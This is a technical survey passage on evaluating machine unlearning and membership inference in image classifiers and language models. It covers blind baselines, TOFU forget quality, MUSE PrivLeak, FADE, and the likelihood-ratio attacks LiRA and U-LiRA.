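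When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap with the training data, the AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers and from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia. They point out that picking the non-members least like the training data itself creates a shift between members and non-members, so the rise may not mean that overlap had been hiding a strong sign of membership. On medical papers filtered this way, a text-only classifier from Meeus and colleagues did as well as the attack, with an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.481 on the unfiltered split. Milder filtering had a similar effect on code, where the text-only AUC was 0.68. This could explain why code had looked like an exception.

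Wang and colleagues explain how even ordinary removal of duplicates can cause a shift. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. The developer removes one if both land in the training set, but keeps both if they land in the test set, because the developer compares test texts only with training texts. Removing duplicates before splitting the data prevents this, but it is too late to do that for models that already exist.

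Research from 2026 supports the near-chance finding for some text but overturns it for other text. Wang and colleagues used copies of each model saved partway through training and compared texts the model had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled stream. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.505. Six attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none reliably beat chance.

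*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tested the OLMo 2 models on data from all stages of training. Members and non-members were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, until a bag-of-words classifier scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text. The best attack still averaged 0.68. On data from pretraining, the first and longest stage, it averaged 0.59. But on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the eight most effective attacks averaged 0.88, and some came close to 1 on the largest model. Repeated exposure does not seem to be the main reason for the high GSM8K scores, since the same attacks averaged 0.90 on a related set of maths problems that the models had seen only 1.25 times on average.

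*Excess Separability* (August 2026) summed up earlier work by describing the true signal as small once the two groups are properly matched. That still fits most web text, but clearly not the maths problems. One reservation about the OLMo 2 results is that Shi and colleagues chose the members to match the non-members' word frequencies. A word-counting classifier is the blind baseline most likely to fail on such data, and a different one might find differences it missed.

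### Why a score near chance does not clear the model

As in the unlearning tests on image classifiers, the attack may be too weak. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) notes that attacks on language models that need less compute often do no better than guessing, and stronger attacks have since succeeded against some models where these failed. Meeus and colleagues show how much the score depends on the attack and the data. They tested attacks on made-up sequences that researchers had planted in the training data of the model CroissantLLM. The loss attack scored 0.51 for sequences that appeared 10 times. For those that appeared 1,000 times, it scored 0.59 and an attack using a second model scored 0.70.

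A distribution shift can also hide a real signal. Shi and colleagues made a second version of their dataset without matching members to non-members. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUC of a loss-based attack by 0.29. It lowered the AUC of another attack, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A score of 0.5 on unmatched data could therefore result from a real signal and an opposite shift cancelling each other out.

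An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative. An attack called ReCaLL puts a known non-member in front of each text, on the assumption that this will disrupt the model's predictions more for members. On GSM8K, the extra text instead served as a worked example and improved the predictions for members. ReCaLL's AUC there was 0.10, so reversing its verdicts would give 0.90. Its AUC averaged 0.46 across all kinds of text, which looks like guessing.

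Even a correct "non-member" result applies only to the exact text tested. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in members from arXiv with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members as members, the loss attack flagged 2.5% of these altered texts. Someone who tested a slightly edited copy of a confidential report could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the report.

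### Using the blind baseline as a second chance rate

These results suggest that an attack should beat both 0.5 and a strong blind baseline evaluated on the same data with the same metric. None of the best published attacks in the table above meets this standard.

Some later benchmarks have the same problem. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) tested WikiMIA-24, which updates WikiMIA with articles from 2024. A blind baseline had an AUC of 0.999, against 0.998 for the best attack. On a set of photographs from Flickr, a classifier using simple image features scored 0.991, while the best attack scored 0.942.

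Researchers still use such datasets, partly because there are few alternatives for commercial models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, acknowledge the shift in WikiMIA but include it for this reason. Their attack gives a model the start of a text and measures how closely the model's continuations match the rest. Against versions of GPT-3.5 it scored up to about 0.64 on WikiMIA, far below the 0.99 that Meeus and colleagues got from the text alone.

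A model may have memorised training data even if an attack on it fails to beat the blind baseline. When that baseline scores 0.99, an attack can hardly score higher, even if the model could recite every member. Blind classifiers also train on labelled examples, which many attacks don't use. An attack can detect a real sign of membership and still score lower than a classifier that has learned which years indicate membership.

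The result also depends on which blind baseline the evaluator tries. On LAION-MI, Emelyanov and colleagues used image features and identified 1.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is about chance. They concluded that the dataset was mostly free of distribution shift. Das and colleagues had already identified 8.9% using the captions. The best published attack identifies about 2.5%, which is better than the image baseline but worse than the caption baseline.

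An attack that beats a blind baseline does not prove leakage. To reduce differences in topic, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder version of WikiMIA that pairs the 2016 text of a Wikipedia summary with a revised text from 2024 or later. The best attack scored 0.64 on it, and the blind baseline of Emelyanov and colleagues scored 0.58. But a model that had learned the older facts from newspapers might find the revised summary harder to predict without having trained on the original. A word-counting classifier cannot reproduce this effect because it has no knowledge of the world.

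A stronger control is to run the same attack on a second model that was trained on none of the texts. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, and counts only the accuracy above what the attack achieves on the second model. If an attack scored 66% on the target and 64% on the second model, only the two-point difference would count as evidence of membership. The second model represents what the target would have been without the texts, so its training should otherwise match the target's closely. Language models that were not trained on the texts are hard to find, because most developers collect their training data from the same web.

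## Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained model

Unlearning researchers can usually train their own comparison model, because they choose the forget set and work with small image classifiers or with language models that learned that set during brief fine-tuning. They must then decide how close an unlearned model must come to the retrained one, and how to measure the distance.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

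Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data and F the forget set. Then A(D) is the original model, and A(D \ F) is the model retrained without F. Training is partly random, so each is one draw from its own distribution of possible models. An unlearning method U takes the original model, D and F, and produces a new model, U(A(D), D, F).

Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as the retrained model A(D \ F). *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as a simple example. It stores its training examples and labels a new one by looking up the most similar, so deleting a stored example gives exactly the model that training without it would have given. Neural networks do not store examples separately, and Brimhall and colleagues know of no exact method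 for them that avoids retraining altogether. The usual approach is to save copies of the model during training, go back to one that the forget set had not yet influenced, and resume training without the forget set.

Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ slightly. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result:

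P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D \ F) ∈ S] + δ

P[A(D \ F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

Both inequalities must hold for every set S of possible models, where S can be all the models with any yes-or-no property, such as reciting a certain sentence. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more often one kind of model can have the property than the other, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε and δ are both 0, unlearning is exact. If 2% of retrained models recite the sentence, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, then at most 1.65 × 2% + 0.1%, or 3.4%, of unlearned models may recite it. The second inequality covers behaviours that unlearned models show too rarely.

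The values of ε and δ also limit how well anyone can tell the models apart. If a tester is equally likely to receive an unlearned model or a retrained one, the tester can identify which it is at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1) of the time. With δ = 0, this limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5, so a guarantee with a large ε is very weak.

Mu and Klabjan point out that a method can satisfy the definition perfectly and still be useless, for example if training and unlearning both output random weights from the same distribution. Their method goes back to a saved copy of the model, trains it on the retain set, and adds random noise to the weights so that the two distributions overlap. Their proof assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset and that the developer knows limits on how steep and how curved the loss is. In their experiments they used batches and estimated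 those limits by sampling, so the proof does not strictly cover the models they tested.

Most unlearning methods come with no proof. Their developers retrain a model and check whether the unlearned one gets similar scores.

### What a retrained model scores on forgotten data

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, made this comparison for image classifiers with randomly chosen forget sets. In one experiment the forget set was 450 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, so random guessing would label 1% of them correctly. The retrained model labelled 75.18% correctly, close to its 75.33% on test images. An unlearned model that scored 1% would have been far from the target of matching the retrained model.

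The right score varies with the dataset and with how much of it the developer deletes:

| Dataset | Chance rate | Share forgotten | Original model on forgotten images | Retrained model on forgotten images | Retrained model on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1% | 100% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
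| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 50% | 100% | 48.3% | 48.0% |

The retrained model's score on the forgotten images falls as the forget set grows, because it has fewer images to learn from. On Tiny-ImageNet, an unlearned model that scores 59% on those images roughly matches the retrained model when a tenth of the data is deleted, but its score is much too high when half is deleted.

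Test accuracy can stand in for the retrained model's score only when the forget set is a random sample. Mu and Klabjan trained a model to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, then removed all the photographs of some of them. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.946 on the removed photographs and 0.984 on the test set. One version of their unlearning method lowered the AUC on the removed photographs to 0.900. Mu and Klabjan count a larger fall as better, but this score is well below the retrained model's. Part of the fall was general damage, since the AUC on the retained photographs also dropped, from 0.999 to 0.971.

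An unlearned model can match the retrained model's accuracy and still leave the forgotten images identifiable. On CIFAR-100, Mirlach and colleagues tested Bad Teacher, a method that trains a model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. It labelled 73.9% of the forgotten images correctly, close to the retrained model's accuracy. But a membership attack to separate the forgotten images from new ones had an AUC of 0.298, against 0.499 for the retrained model. Reversing the attack's predictions gives an AUC of 0.702, not much below the original model's 0.761. The forgotten images stood out because the model gave their correct labels unusually low probabilities.

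### Forget quality in TOFU

Language models need other measures because their answers are free text. TOFU, the test about invented authors, has 20 questions on each of 200 authors. Researchers train one model on all 4,000 questions and another on only the retain set, then make the first model unlearn the authors outside the retain set. *TOFU* (2024) compares the unlearned model with the one trained only on the retain set, using a measure called forget quality, which takes two steps to calculate.

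The first step gives each question a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(correct answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the question, and length is the number of tokens in that answer. Raising P to the power 1/length gives a per-token average, so that long answers are not penalized. The correct answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data. If three wrong answers have per-token averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the correct one has 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A model that has learned the answer has a low ratio.

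*KUDA* (2026) counts a ratio near 1 as successful forgetting, because the model then cannot distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones. This effectively uses chance as the baseline, which is probably too strict. Easley and Farquhar found that a model could often pick out the correct TOFU answers without having trained on them, so a retrained model may well have ratios below 1.

Forget quality avoids this problem by comparing the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. The evaluator calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set with each model, then compares the two lists using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the value x at which the share of ratios no higher than x differs most between the lists. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. The best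 possible value is 1, or 0 in papers that report the logarithm.

*TOFU* uses the truth ratio because raw probabilities vary too much with the random seed. Two models retrained on the same data can assign different probabilities to correct answers that neither has seen, but their truth ratios have similar distributions.

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. Suppose the largest difference between the two lists is 0.2. With a forget set of two authors, or 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.4, which looks like success. With 20 authors, or 400 questions, the same difference gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes, and a high value on a small set may only mean that the test had too little data to find a difference.

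### PrivLeak in MUSE

*MUSE* (2024) tests whether language models with 7 billion parameters can unlearn Harry Potter books or news articles. One of its six measures, PrivLeak, compares how well a membership attack works on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. The attack is Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by the probabilities of its least predictable tokens. It tries to separate texts in the forget set from held-out texts that neither model trained on. *EvoMU* (2026) writes the formula out as:

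PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Suppose the attack's AUC on the retrained model is 0.48. If its AUC on the unlearned model is 0.72, PrivLeak is (0.72 − 0.48)/0.48, or +50%. The forgotten texts still look like training data, so this is under-unlearning. If the AUC on the unlearned model is instead 0.24, PrivLeak is (0.24 − 0.48)/0.48, or −50%. This is over-unlearning, because the forgotten texts now look less like training data than texts the model has never seen.

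These signs assume that members get higher scores than non-members. If an evaluator reverses this convention, each AUC becomes one minus its former value, and the under-unlearned model then has a PrivLeak of −46% and the over-unlearned one +46%. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its published values.

*MUSE* tested eight unlearning methods. Most reduced the model's ability to recite the unlearned texts or answer questions about them, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. An evaluator who only asked the models questions would have missed the leakage.

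PrivLeak also depends on which texts are sampled. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, which can shift PrivLeak by about 8 percentage points. *EvoMU* warns that Min-K% Prob results can also vary a lot between random samples.

### Why a retrained model's AUC can differ from 0.5

PrivLeak uses the retrained model's AUC as its baseline because that AUC is not always 0.5. One reason is a distribution shift between the forget set and the held-out texts. If this shift gives an attack an AUC of 0.60 on the retrained model, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.50 would look perfect compared with the chance rate, but its PrivLeak would be −17%.

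Another reason is that the attacker may also have the original model. Mu and Klabjan ran two attacks on their retrained celebrity classifier, using photographs of 100 other people as non-members. The attack that used only the retrained model's outputs had an AUC of 0.497, and the one that also compared them with the original model's outputs had an AUC of 0.810. The retrained model was not trained on the forgotten photographs, so it could not have leaked them. The original model was trained on them, so the difference between the two models' predictions probably revealed which photographs had been forgotten.

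A retrained model would fail this test if it were judged against 0.5. The choice of baseline also changes which unlearning method looks best. Fine-tuning the original model on the retain set gave an AUC of 0.850, and one version of Mu and Klabjan's method gave 0.678. Their method is much closer to 0.5, but fine-tuning is closer to retraining, at +5% by PrivLeak's formula compared with −16% for their method. Mu and Klabjan treat a lower AUC as better. That makes sense if the concern is an attacker who has a copy of the original model, but it is a different goal from matching a retrained model.

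### How averages hide differences

Forget quality and PrivLeak compare whole collections of scores, so they can miss differences on single examples. For example, the retrained model might have truth ratios of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another, while the unlearned model has 1.5 and 0.5. Forget quality is then perfect because the two lists contain the same numbers, even though the models' truth ratios differ on both questions.

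Mirlach and colleagues compared the predictions of the original classifier and the retrained one on new images, first image by image and then averaged over groups of 128 images. Only 2.6 to 11.5% of the disagreement remained after averaging, and switching models changed the average less than drawing a different group of images did. Their unlearning method relies on this similarity to use the original model in place of a retrained one when setting targets. But it also makes average predictions on new images a weak test of unlearning, because they barely distinguish a model that trained on the forget set from one that did not. The two models disagreed 1.3 to 4 times as much on images in the forget set as on new ones.

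*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports a similar weakness in methods that remove a whole class of images. These methods matched the retrained model on the probability given to the removed class, but not on how the rest was spread over the other classes. A classifier that had never seen a cat might call most cats dogs, while an unlearned one might spread its guesses more evenly. The paper introduces a membership attack that exploits this difference and an unlearning method that imitates the retrained model's spread. On CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the gap to retrained models on this attack by 46% compared with the best earlier method. Attacks that judge each example separately are better at finding such differences, but they need many retrained models.

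### How the choice of answers changes the result

Forget quality also depends on which answers the evaluator uses in the truth ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU and then unlearned 1% of it by gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to make the forget set's answers less likely. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on the logarithmic scale, but the model could recite answers from the forget set word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers in the truth ratio instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05.

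They describe these figures as base-10 logarithms, but a test on 40 questions cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²³, so the figures may be natural logarithms. Either way, −5.03 corresponds to a p-value below 1%, so the test still found a clear difference between the models. The score mainly misleads someone who takes the improvement from −20.73 to mean that the model has forgotten most of the material.

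Cho and colleagues propose a measure that does not rely on prepared answers, called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). Both models answer each question 100 times, and the evaluator checks how probable each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained / p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned / p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers

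The first term is large if the unlearned model would hardly ever give the retrained model's answers. The second is large if the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model would not. If a question has two possible answers, and the retrained model splits 80 to 20 while the unlearned model splits 50 to 50, FADE is 0.193 + 0.223, or about 0.42. Identical models score 0. Cho and colleagues used the FADE between models retrained with different seeds as a practical minimum.

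None of the five unlearning methods they tried on TOFU came close to this minimum, and two of them moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. When Cho and colleagues asked what one author's father did for a living, retrained models guessed plausible jobs such as dermatologist or videographer, while the model unlearned by gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives".

The results for image generators were similar. Cho and colleagues tried to make a model forget Van Gogh's style. FADE was 1.9 between two retrained models and 108 between the original model and a retrained one. It ranged from 149 to 328 for unlearned models compared with a retrained one, depending on the method. Two of the methods scored almost perfectly on the usual test, which only checks whether a classifier still recognises the style. Retrained models responded to requests for a Van Gogh with a consistent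 but wrong style, often in brown and blue with wavy backgrounds. The models from those two methods produced pictures with no particular style, which could reveal to an outsider that someone had removed Van Gogh's.

A high FADE can mean either that a model retains knowledge of the forget set or that it has been over-unlearned, so an evaluator has to read the answers to find out which is the problem. The measure has no upper limit, and a model that produces gibberish can score far worse than the original model, which can answer every question. For images, FADE relies on an approximation because calculating the exact probability of a picture requires too much computation. *TILDE* (2026) has adopted FADE for image generators, while *TULIP* (2026), a later paper on language models, still reports forget quality.

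### Telling the two models apart

Brimhall and colleagues dispense with fixed measures and let an adversary use any test at all. They define computational unlearning through a game modelled on those that cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. The adversary chooses a dataset. A referee trains the original model on it and hands the model over, along with descriptions of the training and unlearning methods.
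2. The adversary chooses a forget set.
3. The referee produces an unlearned model and a retrained model, and presents them in random order.
4. The adversary guesses which is which.

A method achieves computational unlearning if every adversary with realistic computing power wins with probability less than ½ + negl(λ). Here λ is a security parameter, like the length of an encryption key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every positive c. In one version of the game the adversary sees the models' weights, and in the other it can only query them. The standard is much stricter than an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = 1, under which a tester who sees only one of the models could be right 73% of the time.

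Brimhall and colleagues played the game with four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, running 128 trials for each setting. The adversary won more than 60% of the time with random forget sets of every size they tried. The adversary always won when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images.

The adversary used two clues. One was the score from a membership attack, which was usually lower for the unlearned model than for the retrained one, a sign of over-unlearning. The other was how far each model's predictions on the forget set had moved from the original model's, which was much less for unlearned models.

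An unlearned model may resemble the original more closely than a retrained model does, but this is weak evidence that the forget set left a trace. The unlearned model starts from the original and inherits its random quirks, while the retrained model is trained from scratch. The unlearned model would therefore probably be closer to the original even if nothing of the forget set remained.

A theorem in the same paper shows that no deterministic unlearning method can satisfy this definition if training is random. The adversary can run the method on the original model and check which of the two models matches the result. This works whatever the unlearned model remembers, but it requires the original model, which a developer may have deleted. Passing the game would therefore be strong evidence of unlearning, but failing it does not prove that any of the data is left in the model. Brimhall and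 colleagues also show that a method using differential privacy to pass the game would have to add so much noise that the model would be no more useful than an untrained one.

### One run is one draw

The formal definitions compare distributions of models, but an evaluator with one unlearned model and one retrained model has a single draw from each. In the answers that Cho and colleagues collected, three models retrained with different seeds gave "a professional videographer" as the father's job with probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. That answer came from a list of the first model's most probable answers, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, an evaluator could get quite different results for this question depending on which of the three was the baseline.

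Lanyon and colleagues, who found that unlearned models usually vary even more, split the variance of a method's score into two parts:

σ²_overall = σ²_train + σ²_unlearn

The first part, σ²_train, comes from the seed of the original model. The second, σ²_unlearn, comes from the randomness of the unlearning method when the original model is fixed. If an experimenter trains I original models and runs the method J times on each, the variance of the average score is (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)/I. More unlearning runs per model reduce only the second part, while more original models reduce both.

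Lanyon and colleagues measured both parts for accuracy on a forgotten class of images. They also estimated how many original models an experimenter would need for a 95% confidence interval two percentage points wide:

| Method | σ²_train | σ²_unlearn | Original models needed | Unlearning runs on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (corrected code) | 455.2 | 0 | 1,749 | 1 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 184 | 3 |
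| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 12 | 4 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 2 |

For UNSIR, ten unlearning runs on one original model leave a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten original models. Using one original model takes less compute, because training requires more compute than unlearning.

The figures are averages over ten combinations of dataset and forgotten class, and results varied widely between combinations. The figures can also depend on details of the code. Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in SSD's published code. With the original code, the variance due to the training seed was 0.1 on the forgotten class and 120 on the classes the model was supposed to keep.

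Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one adds the retrained model's variance. If the two models come from independent runs, the variance of the difference between their scores is σ²_train + σ²_unlearn + σ²_retrain. Repeating the whole experiment takes a lot of compute for large models, but often little for the ones used in unlearning research. Lanyon and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on TOFU in about ten minutes.

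## Comparing a model with a population of reference models

When training takes little compute, an evaluator can train many reference models, some with a given example and some without it, and check which group the model under test resembles more. The best-known test of this kind is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues, which other researchers have since adapted to unlearning.

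### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Suppose a tester has a target model f and wants to know whether its training data included an example x. Let Q_in be the distribution of models trained on random datasets that contain x, and Q_out the distribution of models trained on datasets that do not. The tester wants the likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

A ratio above 1 means f is more typical of models trained with x than of models trained without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test identifies more members at the same false-positive rate.

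Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce each model to one number, based on the probability p that it gives to the correct label of x. These probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attack converts them to a score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The lemma's guarantee does not survive this step intact, because one number leaves out most of the information about a model. The attack then has four steps:

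1. Draw many random training sets from the same source as the target's, with x in half of them, and train a reference model on each.
2. Record every reference model's score on x.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the scores of the models trained with x and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Find the target's score on x, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

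A Gaussian has only two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation, so the tester can estimate it from fairly few models. The tester can also reuse the same reference models for every example. If the tester trains 256 models, each on a random half of a dataset, then each example has about 128 models that trained on it and 128 that did not.

In this invented case, a tester examines two images, and every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5:

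| | Easy image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Non-member | Member |
| Target's probability for the correct label | 73% | 60% |
| Target's score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean score of models trained with the image | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean score of models trained without it | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.14 | 49 |

A tester who used one threshold for all scores would rank the images wrongly, because the non-member has the higher score. The likelihood ratios rank them correctly. A score of 1.0 on the easy image is exactly average for a model that never trained on it, while a score of 0.4 on the hard image is normal for a model that trained on it and very unusual for one that did not.

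When the two standard deviations are equal, the ratio simplifies to:

ln Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)(s − m) / σ²

Here μ_in and μ_out are the two means, m is the point halfway between them, and σ is the standard deviation. For the easy image this gives 1 × (1.0 − 1.5)/0.25 = −2, and e⁻² ≈ 0.14. For the hard image it gives 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.25)/0.25 = 3.9, and e^3.9 ≈ 49. The attack in effect gives each example its own threshold and puts more weight on examples whose scores change a lot with training.

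To train models with x, the tester has to know x beforehand. An "offline" version of the attack avoids this by using only models trained without x and measuring how unusually high the target's score is compared with theirs. Half of the never-trained models would score 1.0 or more on the easy image, but only about 0.3% would score 0.4 or more on the hard one.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 256 reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members and the simple loss attack identified none, although LiRA's average accuracy was only about four points higher. A low loss is poor evidence of membership because it often just means the image is easy. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly fewer than the 50% expected by chance.

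Some examples are far more exposed than even these averages suggest. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). With the false-positive rate set at 0.1% for each example separately, the true-positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for one example.

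### Language models and 128 references

LiRA was much less effective on text. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia sentences for 20 passes, and the attack identified only 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Later tests on larger language models mostly used weaker attacks because few researchers could afford to train the reference models. The near-chance scores from those tests were therefore hard to interpret.

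Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 to test membership inference attacks. The models had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a large collection of web text. For each attack, the researchers trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, then attacked a target model trained on another random half. Members and non-members therefore came from the same source, so distribution shift could not inflate the scores.

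They chose 128 reference models after testing how much adding more raised the AUC. Going from 1 to 8 raised it by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling the number from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

For the main experiment, they trained each model in one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of compute:

| Parameters | AUC |
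|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Vulnerability did not change steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to be roughly equal across sizes, since the amount of training data grew in step with the model, and they do not have a firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When every model instead trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack identified more members of the larger models' training sets at each false-positive rate.

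The attack worked much better when models saw their training texts more than once. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training. Against a model with 140 million parameters trained on only about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. This supports the explanation that earlier attacks did badly partly because the models had seen most texts only once.

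The study settles part of the earlier dispute by showing that ordinary one-pass training leaves a detectable trace of membership, so a weak attack can score near 0.5 even when a trace exists. The trace was modest, since even this compute-intensive attack scored below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Earlier researchers who found little leakage from models trained on the Pile were probably right that most individual web texts are hard to identify, but any who took chance-level scores to mean that the models had kept nothing were wrong.

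Hayes and colleagues also describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting. This is plausible but not proven, because a better signal than the loss might exist. The choice of signal affected the results on the 140-million-parameter model, where the attack got an AUC of 0.678 using the loss but only 0.576 using the model's raw output scores (logits). The bound also does not apply to other kinds of text, since AUCs were much higher on school maths problems in OLMo 2.

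The model was unlikely to recite even the texts with strong membership scores. The researchers took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest member would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the continuation at least once.

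### Comparing unlearned models with never-trained ones

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. It keeps the group of models trained without x but replaces the other group with models that were trained on x and then unlearned it. If unlearning were perfect, the two Gaussians would be identical, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1.

They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training images. With each unlearning method, they made 40 unlearned models from every classifier, each forgetting a different set of 200 images from one class, for a total of 10,240 per method. Half served as references and half as targets. For every image in the class, 128 reference models had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it.

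The ordinary attack used for comparison trained a single classifier to separate forgotten images from new ones by their losses. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, the ordinary attack fell below 55%, and U-LiRA had two to three times the ordinary attack's advantage over guessing. If the ordinary attack was right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would be right 58 to 62% of the time. The ordinary attack did worse even though it, unlike U-LiRA, could learn from labelled outputs of the target model itself.

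Both attacks rank the unlearning methods similarly, so the one that takes less compute may be enough for a developer who only wants to choose between methods. However, its score is not a reliable measure of how much privacy remains.

Hayes and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 texts of their own. These were 100 random strings, 100 texts containing invented private details, such as a woman's salary, and 100 giving false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheese and cardboard. They made the model unlearn one of these three groups at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%, except on the random strings.

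The PaLM 2 result is weaker evidence than the image result. Each group had only ten reference models, which is few for estimating a Gaussian. The never-trained models were also trained on none of the 300 added texts, whereas each unlearned model was trained on all 300 and then unlearned 100. Some of the difference that U-LiRA detected could therefore come from the other 200 texts, which a proper retrained model would have been trained on.

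The results on random strings show how over-unlearning happens. After two passes of unlearning, the scores of the unlearned and never-trained models overlapped heavily, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped. With further passes the two groups separated again in reverse order, because the unlearned models assigned the strings lower probabilities than models never trained on them did. By the tenth pass, U-LiRA was as accurate as it had been before unlearning.

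Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this by dropping each string from the unlearning process once its probability fell to the never-trained average. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to all random strings. Even with this change, U-LiRA was right more than 75% of the time.

Unlearning could also reduce the privacy of people who had not asked for their data to be removed. On the image classifiers, Hayes and colleagues compared how confidently U-LiRA identified retained images as members before and after unlearning. SCRUB and SPARSITY each made more than half of the retained images examined easier to identify, and NegGrad+ did so for nearly 70%. Many methods keep training on the retain set to preserve accuracy, which can make the model overfit to those images. Because the comparison was with the original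 model, it does not show how many of the images would also have become easier to identify after exact retraining.

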